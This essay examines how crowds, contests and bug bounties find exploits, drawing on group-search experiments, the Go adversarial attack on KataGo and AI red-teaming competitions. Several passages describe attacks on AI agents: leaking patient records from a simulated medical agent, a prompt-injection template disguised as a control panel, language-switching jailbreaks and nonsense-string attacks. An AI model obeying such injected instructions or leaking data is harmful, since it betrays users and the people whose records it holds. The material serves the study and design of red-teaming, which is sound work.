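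Another weakness of the simulation is that it leaves hardly any room for expertise. When neighbouring numbers are unrelated, a method's success in one place doesn't predict its success elsewhere. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with less random arrangements in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) and found that the advantage of diverse groups depended heavily on the amount of randomness. Software and AI models are not random in this sense, since a trick that breaks one program often breaks similar ones. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* also reports that ability tends to matter more than diversity on difficult technical and mathematical problems.

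*Great minds think different* makes a more defensible version of the claim, comparing a varied group with "very bright people who see the world in a similar way". That comparison doesn't rule out hiring people who are both bright and different. The relay also assumes that everyone can see whether a new solution is better than the old one. Someone halfway to an exploit often can't tell, because an attack that is nearly right may fail in exactly the same way as a hopeless one.

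### Who should see whose work

Members of a large group can't all talk to each other all the time, so somebody has to decide how information travels. Early results conflict on how it should travel. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated people who searched for solutions and copied better ones from their contacts. Groups in which everyone could see everyone else improved quickly, but in the long run they did worse than groups in which each person saw only a few neighbours. In well-connected groups, everybody copied an early good solution and stopped looking for a better one.

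In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) had groups of 16 people search a map for oil, using eight different communication networks. Groups did better in the networks that spread information faster, even though the map had features that should have favoured slower ones.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, showed that both results can be right if people copy in different ways. They simulated 100 searchers on a problem with many local peaks, which are solutions that no single change can improve even though better ones exist. Each searcher looked at the solutions of three contacts and considered copying either the most successful or the most common one. The searcher adopted that solution only if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried a small change to their own.

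Slow networks did better when searchers copied their most successful contact, because everyone took longer to settle on the same peak. Fast networks did better when searchers copied the most common solution among their three contacts. Three contacts give only a rough idea of what is popular, so searchers often found nothing worth copying and kept exploring, and a fast network then helped the rare good solutions spread. In every network, copying the most common solution gave better final results than copying the most successful contact. Barkoczi and Galesic don't know how people in the oil experiment decided whom to copy, so their explanation of that result is plausible but unproven.

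*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) instead varied how often group members could see each other's work. Groups of three tried to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 attempts per map, of up to 50 seconds each. Some could see the other two members' latest routes on every attempt, some only on every third attempt, and some never.

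| Contact | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

On average, routes were about equally good with constant or intermittent contact, and worse with no contact. Intermittent contact helped even the members who were in the lead. After two rounds apart, the others had found good stretches of route that the leader's solution lacked, and the leader could copy them.

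Intermittent contact, though, was not significantly better than no contact for finding the best route. It clearly improved the average result, but that matters little to an owner who needs only one person to find the exploit. The stronger lesson for a red team is that constant contact does harm.

In a second version of the experiment, Bernstein and colleagues let participants save their best route and reload it with one click. The number of different routes fell by 20 to 29 percent, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route in 38 or 39 percent of trials. Written notes help a group combine scattered clues, but people who have a saved solution are also tempted to keep refining it. A red team might do better to share a list of everything odd that its members have noticed than a copy of its most advanced attack.

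### The task most like a search for exploits

The letters-to-numbers problems seem the closest of these tasks to a search for exploits, because testers also choose their own probes and use the system's response to each one to choose the next. One member's trick can help everybody, and a test shows whether an exploit works, so the group should usually accept a working exploit once a member proposes it. A red team that already has a promising lead can therefore reasonably hope to do better than its best member.

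But Laughlin's participants knew that a solution existed and what form it would take. Testers with no lead know neither and must first think of places to look, which is more like brainstorming. In two experiments by Schooler at the University of Pittsburgh, individuals searched more broadly than groups when a problem was open-ended or poorly structured, but groups searched just as broadly when it was well structured and had a clearly defined solution. So it probably makes sense for testers to look for leads separately and start talking once they have some.

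The loss from talking too early may be smaller for testers than for Diehl and Stroebe's students, because testers can work at their own computers and type their findings into a shared channel without waiting for a turn. But they can still all pursue the same lead. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers while seeing their neighbours' guesses and scores. Members of a group tended to converge on similar solutions even when a different one was equally good.

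## Whether a crowd can reach an insight that no member could

A team that shares its tricks can solve a letters-to-numbers puzzle in fewer trials than its best member, but the best member would have solved it alone. Some exploits may be too hard for any member to find alone. Suppose an attack combines six ideas, and each is known to 30 people in a crowd of 90. The crowd has all six ideas. But if knowing one idea doesn't make a person more likely to know another, the chance that a given person knows all six is (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729, and the chance that anyone does is about 12 percent.

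In the online shop example, anyone who heard both Ana's fact and Ben's could see the exploit. Six ideas may be much harder to pool, because some of them look relevant only to a person who already understands the others. A specialist in computer memory may not realise that a quirk she noticed years ago is the missing step in an attack on an encryption program, and the cryptographer who needs it doesn't know what to ask her. If only someone who understands every part can put the attack together, and nobody in the crowd does, then each member's chance of finding it is zero, and so is the crowd's, however large it is.

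### Quantity and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished collective superintelligence from quality superintelligence. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that split into parts its members can do in parallel. It improves if it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't do at all. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom notes that one recluse wrote *In Search of Lost Time* and asks whether an office building full of hack writers could produce anything as good.

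An optimizer doesn't need this kind of superior mind to find exploits that people miss. The boat agent found its lagoon by trying many things, and anyone who watches the video understands the trick immediately. The argument about indivisible insight applies only to exploits that require many connected ideas, and nobody knows what share of exploits do.

### Can many weak reasoners make a strong one?

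Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed building a strong reasoner out of weak ones. In outline, it works like this:

1. A person, or an AI model trained to imitate one, receives a question and has a limited time to deal with it, such as a day.
2. If the question is too hard, they split it into smaller questions and pass these to helpers.
3. The helpers do the same, until the questions are easy enough to answer directly.
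4. The answers travel back up, and each person combines the ones they receive.
5. A new model learns to imitate the whole arrangement and takes the person's place in the next round.

If each person passes two questions to separate helpers and this continues for 20 levels, more than a million helpers work at the bottom level. Christiano wanted to make AI systems more capable without making them less trustworthy, but his proposal depends on an assumption about reasoning that matters just as much for a crowd of people.

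Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that he couldn't see how such a system would understand things that none of its members did. He imagined helpers who start out knowing only arithmetic and have one day each, long enough to learn some algebra. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He chose this example because he thought no everyday analogy could explain the method well enough for someone to design with it. If he is right, the helpers would struggle even to break the problem into useful smaller questions.

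Yudkowsky accepted that people who follow rules can carry out a computation without understanding it. In principle, a crowd with enough paper and time could run an optimizer by hand and find whatever the optimizer finds, so a crowd isn't strictly limited to what its members understand. But somebody would have to supply the rules, and the crowd would be acting as an extremely slow computer. A more useful question is whether people can find the same exploits through steps that make sense to them.

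Christiano replied that his procedure would not do better than one person thinking for as long as they liked, and didn't need to. He expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. He thought the dispute was about how far intellectual work can be divided, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

There is a good argument that a crowd can reach an insight that no member could. A researcher can't hold a year's work in mind at once and has to go back to her notes, so her long chain of reasoning already consists of short pieces joined by writing. If she can continue from notes she wrote a month ago, a stranger might be able to continue from them too. Readers can also check a detailed mathematical proof line by line, even if they couldn't have invented it.

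A group can be far more reliable than its members if it votes on each step of an argument separately. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one person judges each step correctly 90 percent of the time. She judges all 100 correctly about once in 38,000 attempts. If nine such people judge each step independently and the majority decides, the group gets all 100 right about 91 percent of the time.

But this calculation assumes that the steps already exist, and someone has to think of them first. Notes also leave out things that the researcher remembers when she rereads them but a stranger can't know, such as which ideas felt promising and why she gave up on others.

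### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide thinking into small tasks, tried this with programmers in autumn 2018. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, describe how 103 volunteers worked on problems that need both mathematics and code. One simple problem was to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes with the shared notes and code, then handed over to someone who had not seen the earlier work.

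The players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. One of them working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem, so 48 hours would have been enough for at least 32. This comparison probably makes the relay look worse than it was, because the players spread their time over many problems. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, so many chains ended in less time than one person would have needed. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a rigorous comparison, and they conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

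The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress but never fixed a line that mishandled the first digit of a number. Finding the error required understanding both the problem and a lot of code, and ten minutes was too short for that. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and sometimes spending the whole turn reading it.

The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step. In one problem about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test for primes, which a programmer can do without knowing what the test is for. Dividing the work helped there, but an earlier player had to understand the problem well enough to see that it needed such a test. In chains where nobody had time to reach that understanding, players had nothing useful to pass on. More practice, or turns set aside for tidying the notes, might have helped.

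### Judging an argument one step at a time

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) tested only whether a group could check a claim. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and never saw the full review. The group accepted the claim only if it accepted every step, based on the judges' combined judgments.

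The judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69 percent of their verdicts were correct. Judges who saw only the claims could not tell true from false, so the arguments helped. But Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. With three other rules, between 55 and 67 percent of the verdicts were correct.

The judges did worse than the nine independent checkers in the calculation above. They disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, so most of the false claims got an average rating above 50 percent, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most voters share.

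Some of the evidence also couldn't be conveyed in short quotations. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. A reader of the whole review could work this out from remarks scattered through it, but the second expert could not find a short quotation that made it clear. Ought hoped that larger arguments, and objections in the experts' own words, would solve such problems. The result partly supports Yudkowsky's worry, although one person can read a film review in a few minutes, and the experiment's strict limits on quotations caused part of the difficulty.

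### The Polymath projects

Mathematicians have divided research problems among volunteers without imposing a time limit. In January 2009, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge asked on his blog whether many people could solve a problem together by posting small ideas as they occurred to them. In the first Polymath project, volunteers looked for an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if you fill a fixed share of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board with enough dimensions, you will complete a line. A proof already existed, but it used advanced methods from another field. Gowers announced success after less than six weeks, when 27 people had written about 800 comments.

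This is good evidence that people can build a difficult argument together in writing, but weaker evidence that a crowd can exceed its best members, because a few people did most of the work. The members also included two Fields Medalists, Gowers and Terence Tao, and nobody knows how long either would have needed alone.

In 2010, volunteers worked together on the Erdős discrepancy problem, which asks whether every endless sequence of +1s and −1s must become very unbalanced if you look only at every second term, every third term, or some other regular selection. They didn't solve it, but they reduced it to a question about a more orderly kind of sequence. A reader of Tao's blog later suggested a connection between the problem and his work at the time. In 2015, Tao proved that the answer is yes, using the volunteers' reduction and a recent advance by two other mathematicians. The volunteers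 had supplied an important part of the proof, but it was completed only when one person understood all the parts.

In 2013, Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie less than 70 million apart. A Polymath project lowered that bound to 4,680. James Maynard then reached 600 with a new method, which Terence Tao had found independently, and the project used it to reach 246. Individuals supplied the new ideas, and the group was very good at improving them. Lowering a bound like this suits a crowd because different people can improve different parts of the argument and can see when they are making progress. Most people who are halfway to an exploit can't tell that they are getting closer.

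### Kasparov against the World

A chess game in 1999 tested a much larger crowd against a stronger opponent. Garry Kasparov, widely regarded as the best player in history, played White on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to vote on Black's moves. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), Kasparov made a move every other day. The move appeared at 3 p.m. with recommendations from four coaches, and people could vote until 9 the next morning. The game ran from June 21 to October 22.

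The coaches were strong players aged 14 to 19. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports three million visitors to the site and about 5,000 voters. Between 90 and 95 percent of the voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest used a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts and many of the others contributed little. Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the world* reports that on one turn, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves.

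Nielsen attributes much of the team's strength to how Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, organised its analysis. She read the bulletin board, corresponded with grandmasters and kept a public analysis tree, a branching record of moves, replies and the arguments for and against each line. People could work on different branches and see which ones others had refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended, even when the other three coaches disagreed.

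On move 35, Kasparov surprised the team by moving his king into a corner, making all but one paragraph of its preparation useless. Several people had contributed to that paragraph. Another coach had suggested that the king might step to a nearby square. Ken Regan, a strong player and computer scientist, considered the corner instead and found that one natural-looking continuation for Black would lose by force. He emailed this to one of Krush's trainers the day before Kasparov played the move. In *Kasparov Versus the World*, Krush describes working through the night with three colleagues from Regan's analysis and finding a reply that held.

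After 50 moves the World still had good chances of a draw. Each side had a queen, Kasparov had one pawn and the World had two. Krush, Regan and Hodges, in *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, went through the remaining moves afterwards, partly with computer tables that give perfect play for simpler positions:

| Move | What Krush recommended | What the World played | Effect of the move played |
|---|---|---|---|
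| 51 | King to a1 | Pawn to b5 | Still a draw |
| 52 | King to c1 | King to b2 | Probably losing, but Kasparov missed the best reply |
| 54 | Pawn to b4 | Pawn to b4 | Losing; queen to d5 would have drawn |
| 58 | Queen to f5 | Queen to e4 | Losing, as queen to f5 would also have been |

Regan later corrected some of the analysis on his own page, also called *Kasparov Versus the World*, but he still thought Kasparov had missed a win on move 53.

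The analysts narrowly lost the vote on move 51. Someone claimed to have stuffed the ballot, and Microsoft replied that this was impossible. Two moves later, one man showed it was possible by giving about 5 percent of the vote to a move that threw away the queen. On move 52, the analysts took about 36 hours to establish that king to c1 would hold. But two coaches recommended the other king move, the moderator spoke against c1, and the fourth coach was unavailable. Some people in the crowd knew the right move, but most voters never saw their analysis.

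The error on move 54 was different, because Krush herself recommended the move. She and her colleagues had got the idea of sacrificing a pawn from their analysis of move 52, where it worked with the king on c1. The king was now on a1, where it was more exposed, and nobody realized how much this mattered. Better voting could not have prevented this mistake, because the World's best analysts made it too.

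On move 58, an email failure kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the voters chose a move that the analysts already knew would lose quickly. Her move would also have lost against perfect play, but it might have held in practice. Marko and Haworth report that the forced win after move 54 was 83 moves long, and Kasparov did not find it in his analysis immediately after the game. The World resigned after move 62.

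Nielsen goes too far in considering the game convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond any member's reach. The World lost, though it came much closer than Kasparov had expected, and nobody tested what Krush or one of the grandmasters could have done alone with the same time. A chess player who commented on the essay argued that slow play removes much of Kasparov's advantage, since everyone can consult books and move the pieces around. He thought that three cooperating grandmasters would be favourites against Kasparov under these conditions, and that the real contest was between Kasparov and Krush's small group, with thousands of voters following her advice.

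The game shows that a loosely organised group can keep a long analysis going for months and use contributions from people who have never met. An earlier World team had far less coordination, and the former champion Anatoly Karpov beat it easily. That suggests organisation helped, although two games against different opponents can't prove it. Chess analysis is unusually easy to divide among people, because a diagram shows everything that matters about a position and anyone can test a proposed move by looking for a reply that refutes it. So even a win for the World would have been weak evidence that a group can find exploits whose parts make sense only together.

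### The Go program that amateurs learned to beat

A case from the board game Go shows the difference between finding an exploit, understanding it once someone else has shown it, and using it. KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it, as they report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games when KataGo played at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs could beat the attacking program.

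The attacker won by setting up a strange position. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of stones, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late and lost the whole ring.

People had played against superhuman Go programs for years without this weakness becoming widely known. Once the researchers had the attacker's games, they could explain the method in a few sentences. One of them, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server, without computer help during play.

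So the exploit was hard to find but not especially hard for one person to understand or use. Good players probably missed it because they had no reason to steer towards such an odd position, whereas the attacking program learned from whatever won. It could also play against KataGo as often as it needed and consult KataGo's evaluations. Nobody offered a thousand amateurs the same access and a prize for beating KataGo by any means, so the case doesn't show that a crowd would have failed.

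With other exploits, people may have a different mix of the three abilities. Someone can make an AI model misbehave by pasting in a string of nonsense characters, without knowing why the string works. A person may also understand an attack fully but be too slow to carry it out. So even if human testers didn't find an exploit, a system's owner can't assume that people couldn't use it once an optimizer, or someone who has one, reveals it.

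Understanding the Go exploit also didn't make it easy to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

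Some of the defences stopped the original attacker. The defenders knew what the attack looked like and could generate as many examples as they wanted, but most of the new attackers that won reliably still did so by capturing a ring.

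## How prizes and rules change what a crowd finds

A large prize for beating KataGo by any means might have led good Go players to find its weakness. Prizes and rules affect who joins a search, where people look and whether they share what they notice, so the same people can find different exploits under different rules.

### From search to payment

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. If the online shop with the loyalty scheme opened one, it would work roughly like this:

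1. The shop publishes the scope: which systems outsiders may attack, which kinds of flaw it pays for, and how much it pays for each level of severity.
2. Bounty hunters search in their own time and at their own expense.
3. A hunter who finds a flaw submits a report with the steps for reproducing it, often through a platform such as HackerOne, which handles reports and payments for many organisations.
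4. The shop's staff repeat the steps and check whether anyone has reported the same flaw before.
5. If the flaw is real, new and within the scope, the shop pays the hunter.

Programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. This saves the owner from paying twice for the same information and gives hunters a reason to report quickly, but it also gives them a reason not to share what they know with each other. Suppose Ana, who knows that cancelled orders return loyalty points, and Ben, who knows about the gift cards, are now rival hunters. Ana's fact alone earns nothing, because the shop doesn't consider it a flaw. If she mentions it to Ben, he can complete the exploit and collect the whole bounty. They could agree to split the money, but neither knows that the other has the missing fact.

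Paying only the first finder also changes which flaws are worth looking for. Suppose that a flaw pays $1,000, that each of n equally good hunters independently finds it with probability p, and that everyone who finds it is equally likely to be first. Each hunter can then expect to earn

$1,000 × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / n

| Hunters | Easy flaw (p = 50%) | Hard flaw (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $10 |
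| 10 | $100 | $9.56 |
| 100 | $10 | $6.34 |

For a lone hunter, the easy flaw is worth 50 times as much as the hard one. Among 100 hunters it is worth only 1.6 times as much, so anyone with unusual knowledge does better to look for flaws the others will miss, which helps the crowd find a wider range of flaws. But a hunter in a crowded programme can also leave for a new one, where nobody has claimed the easy flaws yet.

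### Why hunters move on

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) found that hunters do move on. The researchers collected the rewards that 35 public HackerOne programmes had paid up to February 2016. Within one programme, the chance that a hunter found a kth bug fell in proportion to k^−1.85, while the total earned by that point rose in proportion to k^1.40. A tenth bug was therefore 1.4 percent as likely as a first, and hunters who found one had earned about 25 times as much in total as they had after their first. The expected payoff, the product of the two, had fallen to about 35 percent of its starting value by the tenth bug.

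Across all programmes combined, the expected payoff rose slowly with the number of bugs, k, in proportion to k^0.19. Hunters therefore had a reason to keep searching, but to switch programmes as they did so.

New programmes were especially attractive. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a launch and then declined in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch, which implies about 40 percent as many in the tenth week as in the first. Twitter was one exception, with an almost constant rate. In the simplest version of the analysis, each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month.

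Maillart and colleagues think returns fall because each hunter has a particular set of skills and soon runs out of bugs that those skills can find. This is plausible, and it resembles Raymond's argument about variety among programmers. But the data record bugs found, not hours worked, so a hunter who stopped after two bugs may have run out of ideas or seen a better offer elsewhere. The data also come from before AI tools changed how many reports programmes receive.

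Bug bounty programmes with twice as many hunters had paid for about 2.1 times as many bugs. This figure compares different companies, and a popular company with a lot of software probably attracts more hunters and also has more flaws to find. Doubling the hunters on one unchanged piece of software might increase the number of bugs found by much less, so the figure is compatible with the diminishing returns from running a fuzzer on more machines.

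Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting people who are new to a programme instead of trying to keep those who have already done well. They also suggest raising rewards temporarily after a major software update, when there are new flaws to find. They discuss an auction in which the reward for a flaw starts low and rises steadily until somebody reports it. Only the first reporter gets paid, so a hunter who waits for a higher reward risks getting nothing. The rising reward would compensate hunters as the remaining flaws get harder to find, but the owner would have to guess the right starting reward and rate of increase.

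### How many people a contest should admit

The organiser of a contest often cares mainly about the best entry. Economists have traditionally advised against admitting everyone, because each additional rival makes the others less likely to win and so gives them less reason to try hard. In some models, the ideal number of contestants is two. The counterargument is that more entrants mean more chances of an exceptional result.

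A simple calculation shows when the second effect wins. If results follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, the best of n results is on average

m + c(n) × s

where c is 1.74 for 15 entrants and 1.87 for 20. Suppose that five additional entrants discourage everyone enough to lower the average by 10 points. The best result still improves if s is more than about 75 points. A larger field therefore helps when results vary widely, as they do when nobody knows which approach will work.

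*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested this on 9,661 programming contests that the company TopCoder held between 2001 and 2007. Participants had 75 minutes to solve three problems and competed in separate online rooms of up to 20 people, nearly all with at least 15. Room size varied partly because some people signed up and didn't appear, and different rooms worked on the same problems at the same time, so comparing rooms is almost as good as an experiment.

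Each additional competitor lowered the average score by 4.6 points, from a typical score of about 283. The top score fell by only 0.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change. The results differed sharply between problems that drew on one field, such as geometry, and problems that combined several:

| Effect of one more competitor | One field | Several fields |
|---|---|---|
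| Average score | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Top score | −5.5 | +2.2 |

Boudreau and colleagues treat problems that combine fields as more uncertain, because such problems have no standard method. One of them, about basketball, required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it. On problems of this kind, having more competitors raised the top score even though it lowered the average.

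The gain is small, about 11 points for five more people, and results for 15 to 20 competitors are weak evidence about contests with a thousand. The study also measured scores, not effort. Scores fell just as much in contests without cash prizes, so if people did try less hard, it was probably because they were less likely to come first, not because they expected less money. Still, looking for an unknown exploit is more like the uncertain problems than the routine ones, which favours open entry. Having few competitors is probably better for checking a program against a list of well-known mistakes.

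After TopCoder's programming phase, contestants also had 15 minutes to read their rivals' programs and submit inputs that would make them fail. A successful challenge earned 50 points and a failed one lost the challenger 25, so a challenge was worth submitting only if it had more than a one-in-three chance of working. In a bug bounty, a doubtful report may damage a hunter's reputation but rarely costs any money.

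### A contest with 22 AI models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest to attack AI agents, held in March and April 2025 by the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules that the agent had to follow and a harmful goal for the entrants. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and entrants tried to make it reveal someone else's record. Entrants attacked 22 models, which appeared under false names. The organisers released new scenarios in four waves. An automated judge ruled on each attack immediately, and entrants could appeal to human experts.

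Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Entrants broke every model in every kind of scenario it faced. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists how the organisers divided the $171,800 in prizes:

| Prize money | What it rewarded |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | Breaking the most combinations of model and scenario, with speed deciding ties |
| $45,000 | Successful attacks, each worth an equal share of a fixed sum |
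| $25,800 | Being first to break a model in all of a wave's scenarios |
| $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that models refused |
| $5,000 | A newcomer's first success |

Entrants had to write their attacks by hand and keep them private until 30 days after the contest. This made the crowd a nominal group, so two people who each had half of an attack could not combine the halves without breaking the rules.

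Results were very unequal. According to Gray Swan (2025), 161 people won money. The ten leaders, about half a percent of entrants, had at least 14 percent of the successes and won 31 percent of the prize money. The top earner won $9,262 but finished fourth on the main leaderboard, which shows how much a ranking depends on what earns points.

The top five each broke exactly 924 of the 968 combinations of model and scenario. Two models joined late, so these five had probably broken everything available to them. If so, each of them alone broke as many targets as the whole crowd. In the ARTEMIS study, by contrast, no single professional came close to matching the group. The way exploits were counted may partly explain the difference, because the leaderboard gave no credit for a second exploit against the same target.

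Another contest had a similar split between a few skilled people and everyone else. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day competition with 11 tasks that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box held in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one task and 72 solved all 11. Almost all of the 217 solved the introductory task, but only 74 solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. All but one of these 74 had solved at least ten tasks, so a thousand more beginners would probably have added very little on the last task.

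### Many successes, fewer exploits

The Gray Swan challenge cost less than $3 in prizes per success, compared with roughly $400 per flaw that professionals found in the ARTEMIS study. But the ARTEMIS flaws were distinct, while many successes in a contest can come from one trick.

This happened in Gray Swan's later prompt injection contest. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 almost identical successful attacks, all from one person, who disguised instructions to the agent as the control panel of a simulated world. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but a copy with one word changed counted as new. A model's owner can use the knowledge that a trick works so widely, but it is still one exploit, and a count of successes can make the crowd's findings look far more varied than they are.

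Entrants could also try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. This saves the judges work, and it is one reason a success rate per submission would look much higher than one per attempt.

Gray Swan has since repeated the contest with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. In October 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported a new version with $300,000 in prizes. Repeated launches fit Maillart and colleagues' finding that hunters are most active when a target is new.

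### DEF CON and the hunt for larger flaws

In 2023, more than 2,000 visitors to DEF CON, an annual hacking convention in Las Vegas, attacked eight AI models in 50-minute sessions, which left little time for anything that needs long preparation. In the 2024 contest, participants instead had to submit statistical evidence that a model was worse than its developers had stated.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, published an account by the winner of its prize for the best single submission. The target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a second model meant to block harmful requests. The developers had stated in their published description, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about minorities. Entrants therefore had to show that a whole class of bad answers was more common than the description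 implied, and a single bad answer was not enough.

The winner began with an ordinary attack, getting a dangerous answer by switching between languages and computer code, and earned a small bounty. On the second day, the organisers added a higher reward for substantial flaws, which required hundreds of samples. After talking to an organiser, the winner began to look for uses that the model's description failed to warn about, and found that the model gave legal advice and summarised laws that didn't exist. The winner submitted eight prompts that showed this, and added 12 more when the judges asked for 20. The developers then added a warning about professional advice to the description.

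This is one person's account, but it shows a rule changing what someone looked for. Under a rule that paid for each bad answer, the winner might well have kept collecting variations on the first attack. The judges also helped by saying what was missing while the winner could still add it. A bounty hunter who is rejected after submitting a finished report gets less useful feedback.

### What each rule rewards

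Most prizes for exploits depend on being first, being concise, breaking many targets or impressing a judge.

*資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026), a Taiwanese news report by 商傳媒, describes an example of the first type. The security company Cato Networks offered $10,000 to each of the first three people who broke its tool for monitoring AI agents. The prize gives people a strong reason to start at once but no reason to continue after the third success. Unless the rules forbid it, all three winners could use the same exploit.

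The human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and a rival could take the prize by finding a shorter one. This gave people a reason to continue after someone had broken a target. But the easiest way to win is often to shorten an attack that already works, which can show which words matter without revealing a different kind of attack.

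Scoring people by the number of targets they break, as the main leaderboard of the 2025 challenge did, encourages them to try every target, including the ones they find dull. It also favours a trick that works on almost every target over one that works only in a single unusual case, even if that case is more dangerous.

Judges can reward novelty directly. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* describes a small contest at the 2025 convention that offered four $250 prizes for the most interesting attacks and nothing for speed. But judging takes time, and entrants have to guess what the judges will find interesting. A panel of experts could read only a small fraction of 62,000 successful attacks.

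### Audit contests and salaried teams

Audit contests for smart contracts instead divide the prize money for a flaw among everyone who finds it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money automatically. A thief who finds a flaw can take the money immediately, and the owner often can't reverse the theft, so many owners pay people to look for flaws before they launch the program. They publish the code and offer a fixed sum of prize money, and anyone can submit flaws until a deadline. Judges then group reports of the same flaw and rate its severity before dividing the money.

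Code4rena, a platform that helped to popularise these contests, has used a formula that gives each of n people who found the same serious flaw

10 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ / n

shares of the money. A sole finder gets 10 shares, two finders get 4.5 each, and ten get about 0.39 each. A less serious flaw starts from 3 shares instead of 10, so finding one alone pays almost eight times as much as finding a serious flaw together with nine others.

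People who report an hour late don't lose everything, so they can take time to check their work. The formula still rewards them for looking where others don't. It also makes silence even more profitable, because a sole finder who tells one rival about a flaw loses more than half of the shares. The owner knows the cost in advance, whereas a bounty programme can become very expensive if the software is unexpectedly bad.

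A salaried team can remove the penalty for sharing. If the shop pays Ana and Ben a wage, Ana loses nothing by mentioning the cancellation rule, and a shared list of odd observations gives both a chance to see the connection. This works only if the employer doesn't bring back the rivalry by rewarding individual finds. The team will also be much smaller than a crowd, and its members may have similar training and so miss the same things.

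The rule used in audit contests seems best for coverage. It admits many people, pays for each distinct flaw and pays more for flaws that few others found. A first-finder bounty has a similar effect on where people look, but it wastes more work on duplicates and loses people to newer programmes. Paying by the number of successes is worse because it rewards the same trick repeatedly.

An exploit that needs months of work is a poor bet for a bounty hunter. Suppose that the search takes three months, in which the hunter could have earned $45,000 elsewhere. The chance of success is one in five, and even then there is a 30 percent chance that somebody else reports the exploit first. The bounty would have to be

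$45,000 / (0.2 × 0.7) ≈ $321,000

before the search paid for itself on average. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI raised its highest reward to nearly $172,000 in November 2026. That is about as much as all the prizes in the 2025 challenge together, and in this example it would still be only about half of what the hunter needs.

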